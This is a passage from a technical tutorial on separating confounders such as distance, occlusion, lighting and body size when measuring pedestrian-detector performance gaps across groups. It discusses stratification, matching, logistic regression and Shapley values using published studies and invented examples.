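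The score detects occlusion and does not explain misses. The paper gives only overall miss rates of 27% for heavily occluded pedestrians, 10% for partly occluded ones and 3% for visible ones. The counts in the table still put a rough limit on how much of the 24-point gap between heavily occluded and visible pedestrians distance could explain. About 38% of the heavily occluded pedestrians were more than 20 metres away, compared with 27% of the visible ones. In the extreme case, the detector missed visible pedestrians only beyond 20 metres, and it would have to miss 11% of those to reach 3% overall. If 38% of the visible pedestrians had been that far away, their overall miss rate would have been 4.3%, a rise of 1.3 points.

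These counts leave out 27 labelled pedestrians whom all three training versions of the detector missed. Even if all 27 were heavily occluded and more than 20 metres away, the rate for visible people would rise only to about 6%. The different mix of distances therefore explains at most about 3 of the 24 points. Other differences between the groups, such as crowding, could explain some of the rest.

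### Skin tone

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) was an early attempt to explain a gap between pedestrians with lighter and darker skin in this way. The study used BDD100K, a collection of American street scenes, and grouped pedestrians by skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to predict sunburn. It included only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, because annotators disagreed too often about the skin tone of smaller figures.

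The researchers measured average precision, which summarises performance over all confidence thresholds and penalises false alarms as well as misses. They calculated it with a required IoU of 0.75 and with the usual 0.5. The table shows the averages for eight detectors trained on MS COCO, a general collection of photographs, so both parts of BDD100K were new to them.

| Part of BDD100K | People included | Lighter, IoU 0.75 | Darker, IoU 0.75 | Lighter, IoU 0.5 | Darker, IoU 0.5 |
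|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | All | 67.1% | 55.9% | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| Validation | Not occluded | 74.6% | 62.1% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Training | All | 62.0% | 62.2% | 90.7% | 93.2% |
| Training | Not occluded | 68.6% | 65.1% | 94.6% | 95.1% |

When Wilson and colleagues excluded occluded people in the validation images, the gap at the stricter IoU grew slightly, so they concluded that occlusion did not cause it. But at an IoU of 0.5, the usual threshold for a miss, there was almost no gap. The detectors found people with darker skin about as often as people with lighter skin, but drew less accurate boxes around them.

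The training images, which contain seven times as many labelled people as the validation images, showed no gap when everyone was included, even at the stricter IoU. A gap of 3.5 points appeared only after the researchers removed the occluded people, so occlusion had been concealing it. The validation images did show a gap with everyone included, but they contain only 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. By the researchers' calculation, an estimate from 100 people could be off by 17 points, and confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people.

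They tested time of day with another detector they had trained on BDD100K. At an IoU of 0.75, its average precision by day was 63.9% for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 58.4% for darker-skinned pedestrians. At night, it was lower for lighter-skinned pedestrians, at 41.7% compared with 53.2%. The daytime gap is about as large as the overall gap, so darkness probably didn't cause the overall gap. The reversal at night means little because the night data included only 15 darker-skinned people.

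*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a later test that avoids the shortage of night images. The researchers darkened images from FACET, a dataset with skin-tone labels, in steps by multiplying the pixel values. The detector performed worse as the images became darker, and at every brightness level it did best on people with the lightest skin and worst on those with the darkest. Darkening the same images keeps distance and occlusion constant across light levels, but both may still differ between skin tones. A darkened photograph also lacks the headlight beams and sensor noise of a real night scene.

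### Age and sex by day and night

In a larger study of misses, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K. They labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children, all at least 50 pixels tall and with little or no occlusion. The table gives the detectors' average miss rates.

| Light | Adults | Children | Gap |
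|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 18.80% | 41.25% | 22.45 points |
| Night | 37.72% | 63.20% | 25.48 points |
| All | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.14 points |

The overall gap between children and adults is smaller than either the daytime or the night-time gap because a smaller share of the children appeared in night images, where the detectors missed more people of any age. The published rates imply that about 26% of the adults were in night images but only 12% of the children. Standardising both groups to the pooled mix of day and night gives miss rates of about 46.9% for children and 23.7% for adults. Adjustment often narrows a gap, as in the invented day and night example, but here it widens the gap by 3 points, to 23.2.

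Li and colleagues suggest that the detectors miss children because children are smaller in the image. Consistent with this, they found that the boxes around children were mostly small, as were those around missed pedestrians. But they did not compare children and adults of equal pixel height. Such a comparison would understate the total effect of being a child, but it could show whether the detectors also have trouble with something other than children's size, such as their proportions. If they do, more training images of children might help. If size is the whole explanation, a higher-resolution camera might help more.

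The 50-pixel limit probably makes the measured gap too small, because it excludes a larger share of distant children than of distant adults. Standardising by day and night cannot correct this.

The researchers also checked whether the gap depended on having so many more adults than children. They kept a random 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of the adults, and the gap remained. But a random sample of adults has about the same mix of distances and lighting as all the adults, so this test could not have revealed confounding by either.

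By day the detectors missed 17.2% of men and 17.3% of women, but at night they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women, a gap of 3.4 points. Standardising for light gives a single adjusted gap of about 0.8 points, which would hide this difference between day and night. About four fifths of the people in the night comparison came from EuroCity Persons, so the night gap could be specific to those recordings. Li and colleagues did not check whether the women at night were farther away or in busier streets than the men.

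The skin-tone results come from the BDD100K training images that Wilson and colleagues labelled. The miss rates were 30.2% for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 29.7% for darker-skinned ones, which agrees with the earlier finding that darker-skinned people were at little or no disadvantage at an IoU of 0.5.

### Differences within wide strata

The narrower a stratum is, the more comparable the people in it are. Suppose that light makes no difference and the miss rate rises by one percentage point per metre. If the far stratum runs from 20 to 60 metres, and the people in it are on average 28 metres away by day and 36 at night, the miss rate will be 8 points higher at night. An analyst who sees only the label "far" will attribute those 8 points to darkness. The 5-point gap in the original day and night example could have arisen in the same way, because that example has only two distance strata.

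In *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, Yu, Zoh and colleagues (2024) list as a common error the assumption that cutting a continuous variable into categories fully controls for it. Categories remove the variable's influence completely only if the outcome changes in steps, exactly at the cut points, and miss rates are unlikely to jump at a cut point such as 20 metres.

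The first few strata help most. Suppose that distances are spread evenly over a range, that one group is slightly more common at the far end and that the miss rate rises steadily with distance. Dividing the range into K equal strata then leaves 1/K² of the distortion, which is 25% with two strata and 4% with five. *Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences* gives a similar rule of thumb, that five strata of equal size can remove over 90% of the bias due to a variable, although large datasets may need more. It recommends repeating the analysis with different numbers of strata to see whether the result changes.

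With a fixed number of strata, some bias remains however large the sample is. *Robust Estimation of Propensity Score Weights via Subclassification* (2016) points this out for strata based on the propensity score, a person's estimated probability of belonging to one of the two groups being compared.

The choice of boundaries between levels matters too. Li and colleagues divided images into three contrast levels by splitting the range of measured values into equal thirds. About two thirds of the images (3,933 of 5,933) fell in the middle level, so most of the variation between images was probably still within that level.

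### Empty cells

Narrower groups contain fewer people, and each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. Two attributes with four levels each make 16 groups, and five make 4⁵ = 1,024. The 194,909 pedestrians in the pose study would average about 190 per group, though they would not be spread evenly. The 591 children in the study by Li and colleagues would average less than one per group.

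Zonneveld, Aigner and colleagues (2020), in *Confounding adjustment performance of ordinal analysis methods in stroke studies*, compared stratification with regression in simulated medical data. They generated 1,000 patients with five continuous confounders, divided each confounder into four levels and compared two groups within the resulting 1,024 cells. They estimated the probability that a patient from one group has a higher outcome than a patient from the other, counting ties as half. The true effect was zero, so the correct answer was 0.5. The stratified estimate was off by more than 0.05 in 41.6% of 1,000 runs. Regression, which describes the effect of each confounder with an equation instead of cells, was that far off in 3.3%. With five two-level confounders, which produce only 32 cells, the figures were 2.1% for stratification and 1.8% for regression.

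Increasing the sample to 4,000 patients cut the share of bad stratified estimates to 14.7%, but the estimates were still biased because the strata were as wide as before. The confidence intervals had narrowed around the wrong value, and only 49% of them contained the true one, instead of the intended 95%. Regression had an advantage in this simulation because the confounders' effects had exactly the form used in its equation.

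Small subgroups can also make a gap seem to disappear. Li and colleagues report that three of the four detectors designed for pedestrians no longer had a significant age gap in rain. The published percentages imply that the rain images contained only 20 children, so each child changes the children's miss rate by 5 points. PRNet, one of the three, had a slightly wider gap in rain than in dry weather, at 21.7 points against 20.4, and the gap lost significance because the sample was so small.

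Analysts often leave out groups that are too small or merge them into a category such as "other", according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024). Both practices can hide the combinations of attributes for which a detector performs worst. Merging groups also brings back the differences that the strata were supposed to remove.

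An empty cell is a failure of overlap, the requirement that each attribute value being compared occurs in every combination of the other attributes. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes combinations that cannot occur from those that are missing by chance. Further recording would add more children in the rain to Li and colleagues' dataset. But with a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a 1.1-metre child at 30 metres is only 37 pixels tall, so further recording would never add that child to a slice that requires a height of 50 pixels.

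Pairing each pedestrian with similar ones from the other group doesn't require filling every cell of a grid, but those similar pedestrians must exist. Where they don't, the analyst has to restrict the comparison to combinations that occur in both groups, which changes the question. If the invented day recordings contained no far pedestrians, the analyst could compare only near pedestrians by day and at night. The resulting 5-point gap would not measure the gap for the 700 far pedestrians at night, who account for 315 of the 345 misses.

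## What does pairing similar pedestrians reveal about a weak group?

Matching compares individual pedestrians, whereas stratification compares groups of roughly similar ones. For each pedestrian in one group, the analyst finds the most similar pedestrian in the other group, then averages the differences in the detector's performance within the pairs. People 29 and 31 metres away can form a pair even if a stratum boundary at 30 metres would separate them.

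In a 2023 study, Gannamaneni and colleagues used a simple version, nearest-neighbour matching, to examine two simulated figures that a neural network recognised less well than the rest.

### How the pairing works

Let X and Y be two slices, and P(x) the network's score for pedestrian x. The raw gap is here a difference between average scores instead of miss rates:

raw gap = mean of P(x) over X − mean of P(y) over Y

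For the paired gap, the researchers take each pedestrian in the smaller slice and find the nearest one in the larger slice, using the recorded attributes other than the one under study. They rescale each attribute to run from 0 to 1 and calculate a dissimilarity d:

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₅ − y₅)²]

They drop pairs with a dissimilarity above 0.2 and average the rest:

paired gap = mean of P(x) − P(y) over all pairs with d(x, y) ≤ 0.2

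The five attributes are the distance from the car, the visible share of the body, the number of pixels the body covers, the area of the box around it and the position of the box's left edge. A pedestrian in the larger slice can be paired with several in the smaller one.

In this invented example, distances in the dataset run from 0 to 100 metres, pixel counts from 0 to 50,000, box areas from 0 to 100,000 pixels and left edges from 0 to 1,920. A pedestrian from the weak slice has two possible partners.

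| | Distance | Visible | Body pixels | Box area | Left edge | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak slice | 30 m | 80% | 450 | 1,210 | 960 | 0.42 |
| Candidate A | 36 m | 75% | 300 | 840 | 1,056 | 0.50 |
| Candidate B | 31 m | 50% | 260 | 1,140 | 900 | 0.35 |

Candidate A differs by 0.06 in rescaled distance, 0.05 in visibility and 0.05 in left edge. The differences in pixels and box area are below 0.004, so the dissimilarity is about 0.09. Candidate B has a smaller difference in distance but differs by 0.30 in visibility alone, which gives a dissimilarity of 0.30. The method picks A, and would form no pair if B were the only candidate. The pair with A contributes 0.50 − 0.42 = 0.08 to the average.

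Gannamaneni and colleagues call the partner a counterfactual, by which they mean a similar pedestrian who already exists in the data. The word usually refers to what would have happened to the same pedestrian under a different condition. They chose their version because rendering new scenes for a large number of pedestrians would take too much computing, even in a simulator. The partner may differ from the original in pose, background or anything else the table does not record. A single pair therefore does not explain why the network did badly on one person, and only the average over many pairs can support a conclusion about the attribute.

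### The simulated town

The images come from an earlier dataset that Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila presented in *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving by Extraction of Object-Level Annotations* (2021). They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and a map of a small town with narrow roads, where pedestrians are often close to the car. For each recording, they placed 150 pedestrians at random points on the pavements, added 30 vehicles and let a car with a camera drive around. The weather was always CARLA's default daytime setting.

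CARLA builds its pedestrians from 26 ready-made body models, 20 adults and six children, each with its own clothes and skin colour. The simulator did not record which model each visible pedestrian belonged to, so the researchers added a sensor that sends out rays from the car and records the first pedestrian each ray hits. The sensor can miss people with only a few visible pixels, so some of the most heavily occluded pedestrians were left out of the data.

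The 2023 study used the dataset's 7,394 training images, out of 10,099 in total, which provided 24,424 pedestrians after filtering. It tested DeepLabv3+, a semantic segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. For each person, the researchers cropped the image to the person's box and calculated IoU from the pixels labelled as pedestrian instead of from two boxes.

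A drop in this score does not necessarily mean more misses. If IoU fell from 0.9 to 0.7, a person's outline would be less accurate, but the person would still be detected. The network also doesn't separate pedestrians from one another. If two people overlap, a crop may contain parts of both, and the person behind can score above 0 even if the network found only the one in front. According to the 2021 paper, overlaps can make the scores wrong.

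### Two weak body models

Gannamaneni and colleagues compared the two body models with the lowest average IoU, numbers 9 and 23, with the four highest. Each gap in the table is the stronger body model's IoU minus the weaker one's.

| Compared with | Model 9, raw gap | Model 9, paired gap | Model 23, raw gap | Model 23, paired gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
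| Model 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| Model 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| Model 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

The two weak models have similar raw gaps, so a tester who looked only at those would probably treat them alike. After pairing, most of the gap disappeared for model 9. The researchers concluded that some other property made its pedestrians difficult to detect, and that the model itself was not a systematic weakness. For model 23 the gaps grew slightly, so its pedestrians were, if anything, in easier circumstances overall than those of the strong models. The researchers considered model 23 a likely real weakness and suggested that more training data could help.

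As a control, they also paired pedestrians at random. This left the gaps within about 0.01 of the raw ones, so the gap for model 9 shrank because the partners were similar, not simply because they were paired.

The gap between models 8 and 9 shrank less than the others, and about a third of it remained. This may be because the method starts from the smaller slice, so this comparison covers different circumstances from the others. Model 9 has fewer pedestrians than models 4, 24 and 26, so those three comparisons estimate how the other models would do where model 9's pedestrians were. Model 8 has fewer than model 9, so the fourth estimates how model 9 would do where model 8's pedestrians were. The results can differ if the effect of the body model depends on distance or occlusion.

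Even for model 23, where the result is clearer, the paired gap does not show which attribute the network has trouble with, because a body model combines height, build, clothing and skin colour.

### Do the attributes predict the score?

Pairing can remove a distortion only if the recorded attributes are related to performance. To check whether they are, the researchers paired every pedestrian with the most similar other one in the dataset, regardless of body model, and measured the standard deviation of the score differences within pairs. It would be 0.41 for independent scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it was 0.35 for random pairs. Pairing by a single attribute lowered it by up to 13%, to about 0.30, and adding more attributes lowered it further, with diminishing returns.

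They then asked how large a gap the attributes could produce. In a simplified model, the pedestrians belong to two equally common groups, one in easier circumstances than the other. The difference between the groups' average scores is then

Δμ = √[2 × (σ²random − σ²matched)]

where the two σ are the standard deviations for random pairs and for pairs matched on all five attributes. The researchers put Δμ at roughly 0.2, about the size of the raw gaps. Differences in distance, visibility and the other recorded attributes could therefore be large enough to account for the whole gap of model 9.

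The check also shows that even the best single attribute accounts for only about 24% of the variance, since it lowers the standard deviation by 13%. Much of the rest may come from chance or from factors missing from the table, such as pose and contrast with the background. If one of these factors differed between two body models, pairing on the five attributes would not remove its effect.

### Pedestrians without a partner

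Matching also splits the larger slice into pedestrians who were matched and those who were not. Gannamaneni and colleagues suggest using this split to look for the real cause of a weakness.

| Slice divided | Matched to | Average IoU of partners | Average IoU of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 4 | Model 9 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Model 24 | Model 9 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Model 26 | Model 9 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
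| Model 9 | Model 8 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

When pedestrians of strong models were in circumstances like those of model 9, the network did about as badly on them as on model 9 itself. It did better on the model 9 pedestrians who resembled those of model 8. The division uses only the attributes, not the scores, so these differences are evidence that the attributes matter.

A developer could now compare partners with non-partners on each attribute. If the partners from model 4 were mostly more than 40 metres away and the non-partners mostly within 20, distance would be the first attribute to suspect. The study leaves this step to future work and does not identify the attribute that causes model 9's low scores.

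The averages also imply that at most about 24% of model 4's pedestrians were used as partners, because otherwise model 4's overall average could not lie 0.163 above model 9's, as it must. Since the two slices are of similar size, each partner must have been used about four times on average. If both slices had the same mix of attributes, chance alone would leave only around 40% of model 4's pedestrians without a pair, not 76%. Either model 9's pedestrians were often in circumstances that were rare for model 4, or many of model 9's entries show the same simulated person in successive images and were matched to the same few partners.

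By the same reasoning, at most a third of model 9's pedestrians were partners for model 8. Comparing the two models therefore reveals little about the rest, on whom the network did worst.

### Complete misses left out

The study excluded pedestrians more than 100 metres away, those with exceptionally large boxes, and all those with an IoU of 0. This last group contains the people the network missed completely, who matter most for safety. In an invented example, two body models each appear 100 times in identical circumstances.

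| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 100 | 100 |
| IoU of 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Average IoU of the others | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average IoU of all | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The network completely misses the weak model four times as often, and the true gap in average IoU is 0.18. The exclusion reduces the measured gap to 0, and even perfect matching on every recorded attribute would not recover the true gap.

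This is collider bias, because selection depends on the outcome. Both the body model and the contrast with the background influence whether a pedestrian's IoU is above 0. A pedestrian with a difficult model may stay in the dataset only if the contrast is good, whereas one with an easy model stays in even if the contrast is poor. Among the pedestrians who remain, those with the difficult model have better contrast on average, although model and contrast were unrelated before selection. Contrast is not among the five attributes, so pairing cannot correct for it.

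Excluding complete misses will usually make a difficult model look less difficult. Model 23's gap remained large anyway, which strengthens the evidence that it is difficult. The finding that model 9 is harmless is weaker, because the table would not show a higher rate of complete misses for that model. A better analysis would count each miss as a score of 0 and also compare miss rates within the pairs.

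### Body size as part of the comparison

Three of the five attributes depend partly on the body model. A smaller body covers fewer pixels and has a smaller box, and a parked car may hide more of it. If a body model's small size causes its low scores, pairing on these attributes overadjusts.

This concern is especially relevant here because the simulator placed pedestrians at random. Body model and distance should therefore be unrelated except by chance, and the raw gap would be close to the model's total effect. Chance may still have mattered, since a car waiting at a junction could record the same person many times. But if model 9 is small, its size could also explain the difference in attributes.

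The 2021 paper's text does not describe models 9 and 23, but it reports that the child models are about half as tall as the adults. It also reports that the network did worse on one child, model 12, than on model 26, an adult with a similar number of training examples. If model 9 were also a child, its height could explain its low scores, and it would be wrong to rule out the pedestrian model itself as a cause.

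The rescaling makes the result harder to interpret because it gives size a lot of weight near the car and almost none far away. With a 90-degree field of view and a width of 1,920 pixels, the camera has a focal length of 960 pixels. If a fully visible child is half as tall as a 1.7-metre adult and their boxes have typical proportions, their rescaled box areas differ by only about 0.005 when both are 40 metres away. That difference counts as much as half a metre of distance, so the child's partner would probably be an adult at about 40 metres with a box four times as large. At 5 metres the difference in area is 0.33, and the best partner would be an adult 9 or 10 metres away.

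For a child model, the paired gap would therefore include most of the effect of size among distant pedestrians but little of it among near ones, so it would equal neither the total effect nor the direct effect. This also means that pairing could have hidden a size effect for model 9 only if many of its pedestrians were close to the car, which is possible in a town with narrow roads.

Repeating the pairing without pixel count and box area would help settle the matter. The 2021 dataset also allows a more direct test. The researchers placed each of the 26 models 12 metres in front of the car, facing in five directions, and rendered 181 images by day and 181 at night. Distance and occlusion are identical in these images, so comparing model 9 with the four strong models would show model 9's total effect at that distance.

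### How certain are the paired gaps?

The study reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of pairs behind each gap, but the uncertainty can be roughly estimated. The 26 models average 939 pedestrians each. With 900 independent pairs and a standard deviation of 0.3, a 95% interval would extend about 0.02 to either side of the gap. It would extend about 0.03 if each partner were used in four pairs, and more if the same simulated person appeared in many images.

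On this estimate, the gaps of 0.22 to 0.24 for model 23 are far too large to be chance. In most comparisons, the gaps for model 9 are compatible with no effect, but also with a modest effect of perhaps 0.03. The four comparisons for each weak model all use the same weak pedestrians, so they are not independent. Choosing the best and worst of 26 models from the same data also tends to exaggerate the raw gaps.

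The limit of 0.2 could also affect the results. It allows two otherwise identical people to differ by 20 metres in distance. Most partners are probably more closely matched than that, but the study does not show how alike the paired groups were. Analysts normally check this by comparing the average of each attribute in the two groups after matching. They can also repeat the analysis with limits such as 0.05 and 0.1. A stricter limit makes pairs more alike but drops more pedestrians, starting with those in unusual circumstances.

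All the scores come from images the network was trained on, so the gaps describe how well it learned these examples and may be different on new images. In the 2021 paper, the difference between training and test performance varied between body models, and for some models the network did better on the test images. The researchers thought the small number of test images per model might explain this.

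### Exact and propensity-score matching

Exact matching only pairs pedestrians with identical values, for example two unoccluded adults in daylight. It doesn't need a formula for how dissimilar two pedestrians are, but hardly any two have exactly the same distance and pixel count. Rounding the values creates more pairs, but the paired pedestrians can then differ, as they can within strata.

Propensity-score matching pairs people who have a similar estimated probability of belonging to the weak group, which the analyst usually calculates with a regression. Each attribute counts according to how strongly it distinguishes the groups, so the analyst doesn't have to decide how many metres equal how many pixels. The method is also practical when there are too many attributes to find pairs that are similar on all of them.

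However, people with the same score can be quite different. If the weak group is more often far away and more often occluded, a near, half-hidden person and a distant, fully visible one may both score 0.5. Pairing them is acceptable when estimating an average, because over many pairs the two groups should end up with similar mixes of distance and occlusion. It would be less useful for finding out what the partners of model 9 have in common. Nearest-neighbour matching has an advantage there, because the people in each pair are alike in ways a developer can inspect.

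### Weak slices in real images

Road recordings rarely come with a list of each pedestrian's attributes. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) generated the attributes automatically with CLIP, a neural network that matches images to text descriptions. The search algorithm SliceLine then ranked groups of pedestrians defined by one or two attributes, favouring groups with high error rates and many members.

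For a Faster R-CNN detector on BDD100K, the worst of the top five slices contained 14% of the pedestrians and had an estimated error rate of 22%, compared with about 6% overall. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of the weak slices, both for this detector and for a segmentation network on Cityscapes.

CLIP makes mistakes, so the researchers corrected the error rates. Let C be the pedestrians whom CLIP assigns an attribute, and p the share of them who really have it. Let q be the share of the others who really lack it. If the detector's errors are unrelated to CLIP's, then

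corrected error rate = [q × error rate in C − (1 − p) × error rate outside C] / (p + q − 1)

Suppose a detector misses 14% of the people labelled as wearing dark clothes and 6% of the others, with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9. The corrected miss rate is (0.9 × 14% − 0.2 × 6%) / 0.7 = 16.3% for people who really wear dark clothes and 4.9% for everyone else, so the gap widens from 8 to 11.4 percentage points.

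This gap accounts for wrong labels, but not for the possibility that people in dark clothes were more often recorded at night. The search did not include time of day as an attribute, although BDD100K contains many night scenes. Darkness could also affect the labels, since CLIP recognised only about 30% of the brightly dressed people in BDD100K as brightly dressed. The correction assumes that CLIP's errors are unrelated to the detector's, so it is no longer exact if poor light causes both. The researchers found that this assumption did not always hold in their experiments.

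Gannamaneni and colleagues removed small pedestrians, partly because CLIP could not label them reliably and partly because size would otherwise have dominated the search. The remaining slices could still differ in size, distance and light. The researchers tested their method on 200,000 artificial records, but they deliberately generated these without correlations between attributes, so the test does not show how the method performs when attributes are correlated. In their conclusion, they leave distinguishing correlation from causation to a later root-cause analysis, and suggest the pairing method as a possible way to do it.

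## What can regression and models that predict misses separate?

Stratification and matching need pedestrians who resemble one another, and these become scarcer as the list of attributes grows. Regression avoids this problem by assuming an equation for how the attributes combine, so every pedestrian contributes to the estimates. If the equation is wrong, the estimates will be wrong too. More flexible models can predict misses without a fixed equation, but it is harder to tell what each attribute contributes.

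### Logistic regression

Miss rates lie between 0 and 100%, but a straight-line equation can predict values outside that range. Logistic regression avoids this by working with log odds. The odds of a miss are the chance of a miss divided by the chance of a detection, and the log odds are their natural logarithm. A miss rate of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 and log odds of −2.94.

For the invented day and night example, the equation is

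log odds of a miss = b₀ + b₁ × night + b₂ × far + b₃ × night × far

Here "night" is 1 for a pedestrian recorded at night and 0 by day, and "far" is 1 for a far pedestrian and 0 for a near one. The product term lets the effect of darkness depend on distance. The equation has four coefficients for four groups, so it reproduces all four miss rates exactly, and an analyst can work out the fit by hand.

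| Coefficient | Calculation from the groups' log odds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ (intercept) | Day, near (5%) | −2.94 |
| b₁ (night) | −2.197 + 2.944 | 0.75 |
| b₂ (far) | −0.405 + 2.944 | 2.54 |
| b₃ (interaction) | (−0.201 + 0.405) − 0.747 | −0.54 |

The coefficient of 0.75 for night applies only to near pedestrians, for whom the product term is zero. For far pedestrians, night adds only 0.20 to the log odds. If the analyst entered distance in metres, the night coefficient would describe a pedestrian 0 metres from the car. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) therefore recommend measuring such a variable from a value common in the data, for example 20 metres.

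To convert the fit back into miss rates, the analyst predicts each pedestrian's chance of a miss twice, once with night set to 1 and once with it set to 0, keeping distance unchanged. The average difference is 5 percentage points, the same as the adjusted gap from standardisation.

### An interaction on one scale but not another

Night adds 5 percentage points to the miss rate at both distances, but the product term is not zero. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives formulas for interaction on three scales, and the choice of scale changes the conclusion here.

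| Scale | Effect of night, near | Effect of night, far | Interaction | Value if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in miss rates | 5 points | 5 points | 45 − 40 − 10 + 5 = 0 | 0 |
| Ratio of miss rates | 2.00 | 1.13 | (45 × 5)/(40 × 10) = 0.56 | 1 |
| Odds ratio | 2.11 | 1.23 | 1.23/2.11 = 0.58 | 1 |

The odds ratios are the exponentials of 0.75 and 0.20. All three rows describe the same detector, so a report of an interaction between darkness and distance means little unless it states the scale. According to *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*, epidemiologists usually test the product term in a logistic model, although differences in risk are more meaningful. Differences in risk are also more meaningful for pedestrians, since darkness causes five more misses per 100 people at either distance.

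Analysts often drop a product term that is not statistically significant. In this example its standard error is 0.30, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.13 to 0.05 and just includes zero. Without the term, the best fit gives night an odds ratio of 1.44 at both distances. In the fitted miss rates, night adds 2.3 percentage points for near pedestrians and 8.8 for far ones. The average over all pedestrians is 5.2 points, close to the correct figure, but the apparent increase with distance comes entirely from the equation.

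A regression model also gives estimates for combinations of attributes that are missing from the data, without warning that they are missing. If the crew had recorded no far pedestrians by day, a logistic model without a product term would apply the odds ratio for darkness among near pedestrians, 2.11, to far ones. It would predict a daytime miss rate of 28% for far pedestrians instead of the true 40%, so darkness would seem to add 17 percentage points to their miss rate.

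### Distance and pixel height in one model

When two attributes are strongly correlated, a regression has little information for separating their effects. In linear regression with two attributes whose correlation is r, the standard error of each coefficient is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The same is roughly true of logistic regression.

The correlation between distance and pixel height greatly increases the standard errors of their coefficients. Suppose that adults are between 1.5 and 1.9 metres tall and between 5 and 80 metres away, and that the logarithms of both are evenly spread. Body height then accounts for only 0.7% of the variance in the logarithm of pixel height, and distance accounts for the rest. The standard errors are about 12 times as large as they would be without the correlation, and offsetting this would require about 140 times as many pedestrians.

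*A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* warns that the coefficients can even have misleading signs. Let A be the coefficient of log distance and B that of log pixel height. When a person moves away, log pixel height falls by as much as log distance rises, so the log odds of a miss change by A − B per unit of log distance. One hypothetical sample might give A = 1 and B = −2, and another A = −0.5 and B = −3.5. A − B is 3 in both, so the two models predict almost the same miss rates for real pedestrians. But the negative A in the second model seems to show that distance makes misses less likely.

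Adding log body height to the model makes the problem worse. With a single focal length, any one of the three logarithms can be calculated exactly from the other two, and *Regression with Highly Correlated Predictors* explains that the coefficients then have no unique solution.

The rule of thumb reported in the ecology guide, that two variables with a correlation above 0.7 should not be in the same model, is poor advice for causal questions. Schisterman, Perkins and colleagues (2017), in *Collinearity and Causal Diagrams*, compared models with and without a third variable that was a mediator, a confounder or a collider. When the model suited the causal structure, even an almost perfect correlation did not bias the estimate of the total effect, but only made it less precise.

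A model for the total effect of distance should leave out pixel height because pixel height is a mediator, not because the two are correlated. A model for the effect of occlusion should keep distance, since dropping it would make the estimate more precise but mix in some of the effect of distance.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often list all the coefficients of a regression in their second table. Westreich and Greenland coined the phrase "Table 2 fallacy" for the mistake of reading all these coefficients as the same kind of effect. In their example, age and smoking influence the risk of HIV infection, and all three influence the risk of stroke. A model containing all three can give the total effect of HIV on stroke, but its coefficient for smoking is only a direct effect because it leaves out whatever smoking does through HIV.

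Distance and occlusion have the same relationship. In an invented example, 20% of near pedestrians and 50% of far ones are occluded. Occlusion adds 30 percentage points to the miss rate, and distance adds another 10 for unrelated reasons. A regression of the miss rate on both gives coefficients of 30 and 10, so occlusion looks three times as important. But moving everyone from near to far would also occlude another 30% of them, which adds 0.3 × 30 = 9 points. The total effect of distance is therefore 19 points, and estimating it requires a second model that leaves out occlusion.

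Unrecorded variables can bias some coefficients and not others. Suppose people on wide roads are farther from the car, and glare from oncoming traffic there causes additional misses. If road width affects occlusion only through distance, a model with occlusion, distance and crowding still gives the right coefficient for occlusion. The distance coefficient is wrong because it includes some of the effect of glare. The crowding coefficient is also wrong, because crowding and road width both influence distance. This makes distance a collider, and holding it fixed creates an association between crowding and road width.

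*The Table 2 Fallacy*, a tutorial from the makers of the causal-graph drawing program DAGitty, concludes that an analyst can usually interpret at most one coefficient per model as a total effect. A developer who wants the total effects of distance, darkness and occlusion needs a separate model for each.

### Random forests and Shapley values

An error-prediction model uses a pedestrian's attributes, not the image, to predict whether the detector will miss that person. A common choice is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree splits the pedestrians by a series of conditions, such as "farther than 25 metres" and then "less than half visible". Its prediction for a pedestrian is the share of misses among the training examples that meet the same conditions. The trees differ because each uses a random sample of the data and considers only some of the attributes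 at each split.

A forest can represent thresholds and interactions that the analyst did not anticipate, but it has no coefficients, so analysts often use Shapley values to interpret it. These come from a 1953 method in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are the attributes, and the payoff is the difference between the forest's prediction for one pedestrian and its average prediction. The method reveals the attributes' values one at a time and credits each attribute with the resulting change in the prediction. An attribute's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

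With two attributes there are only two orders. If v is the prediction when only some attributes are known, then

credit for night = ½ × [v(night) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(night, far) − v(far)]

The forest needs a value for every attribute, so the analyst has to define v(night) when the distance is unknown. For conditional Shapley values, v(night) is the average prediction over the pedestrians recorded at night. For interventional values, it is the average prediction after setting night to 1 for everyone in the dataset and leaving their distances unchanged.

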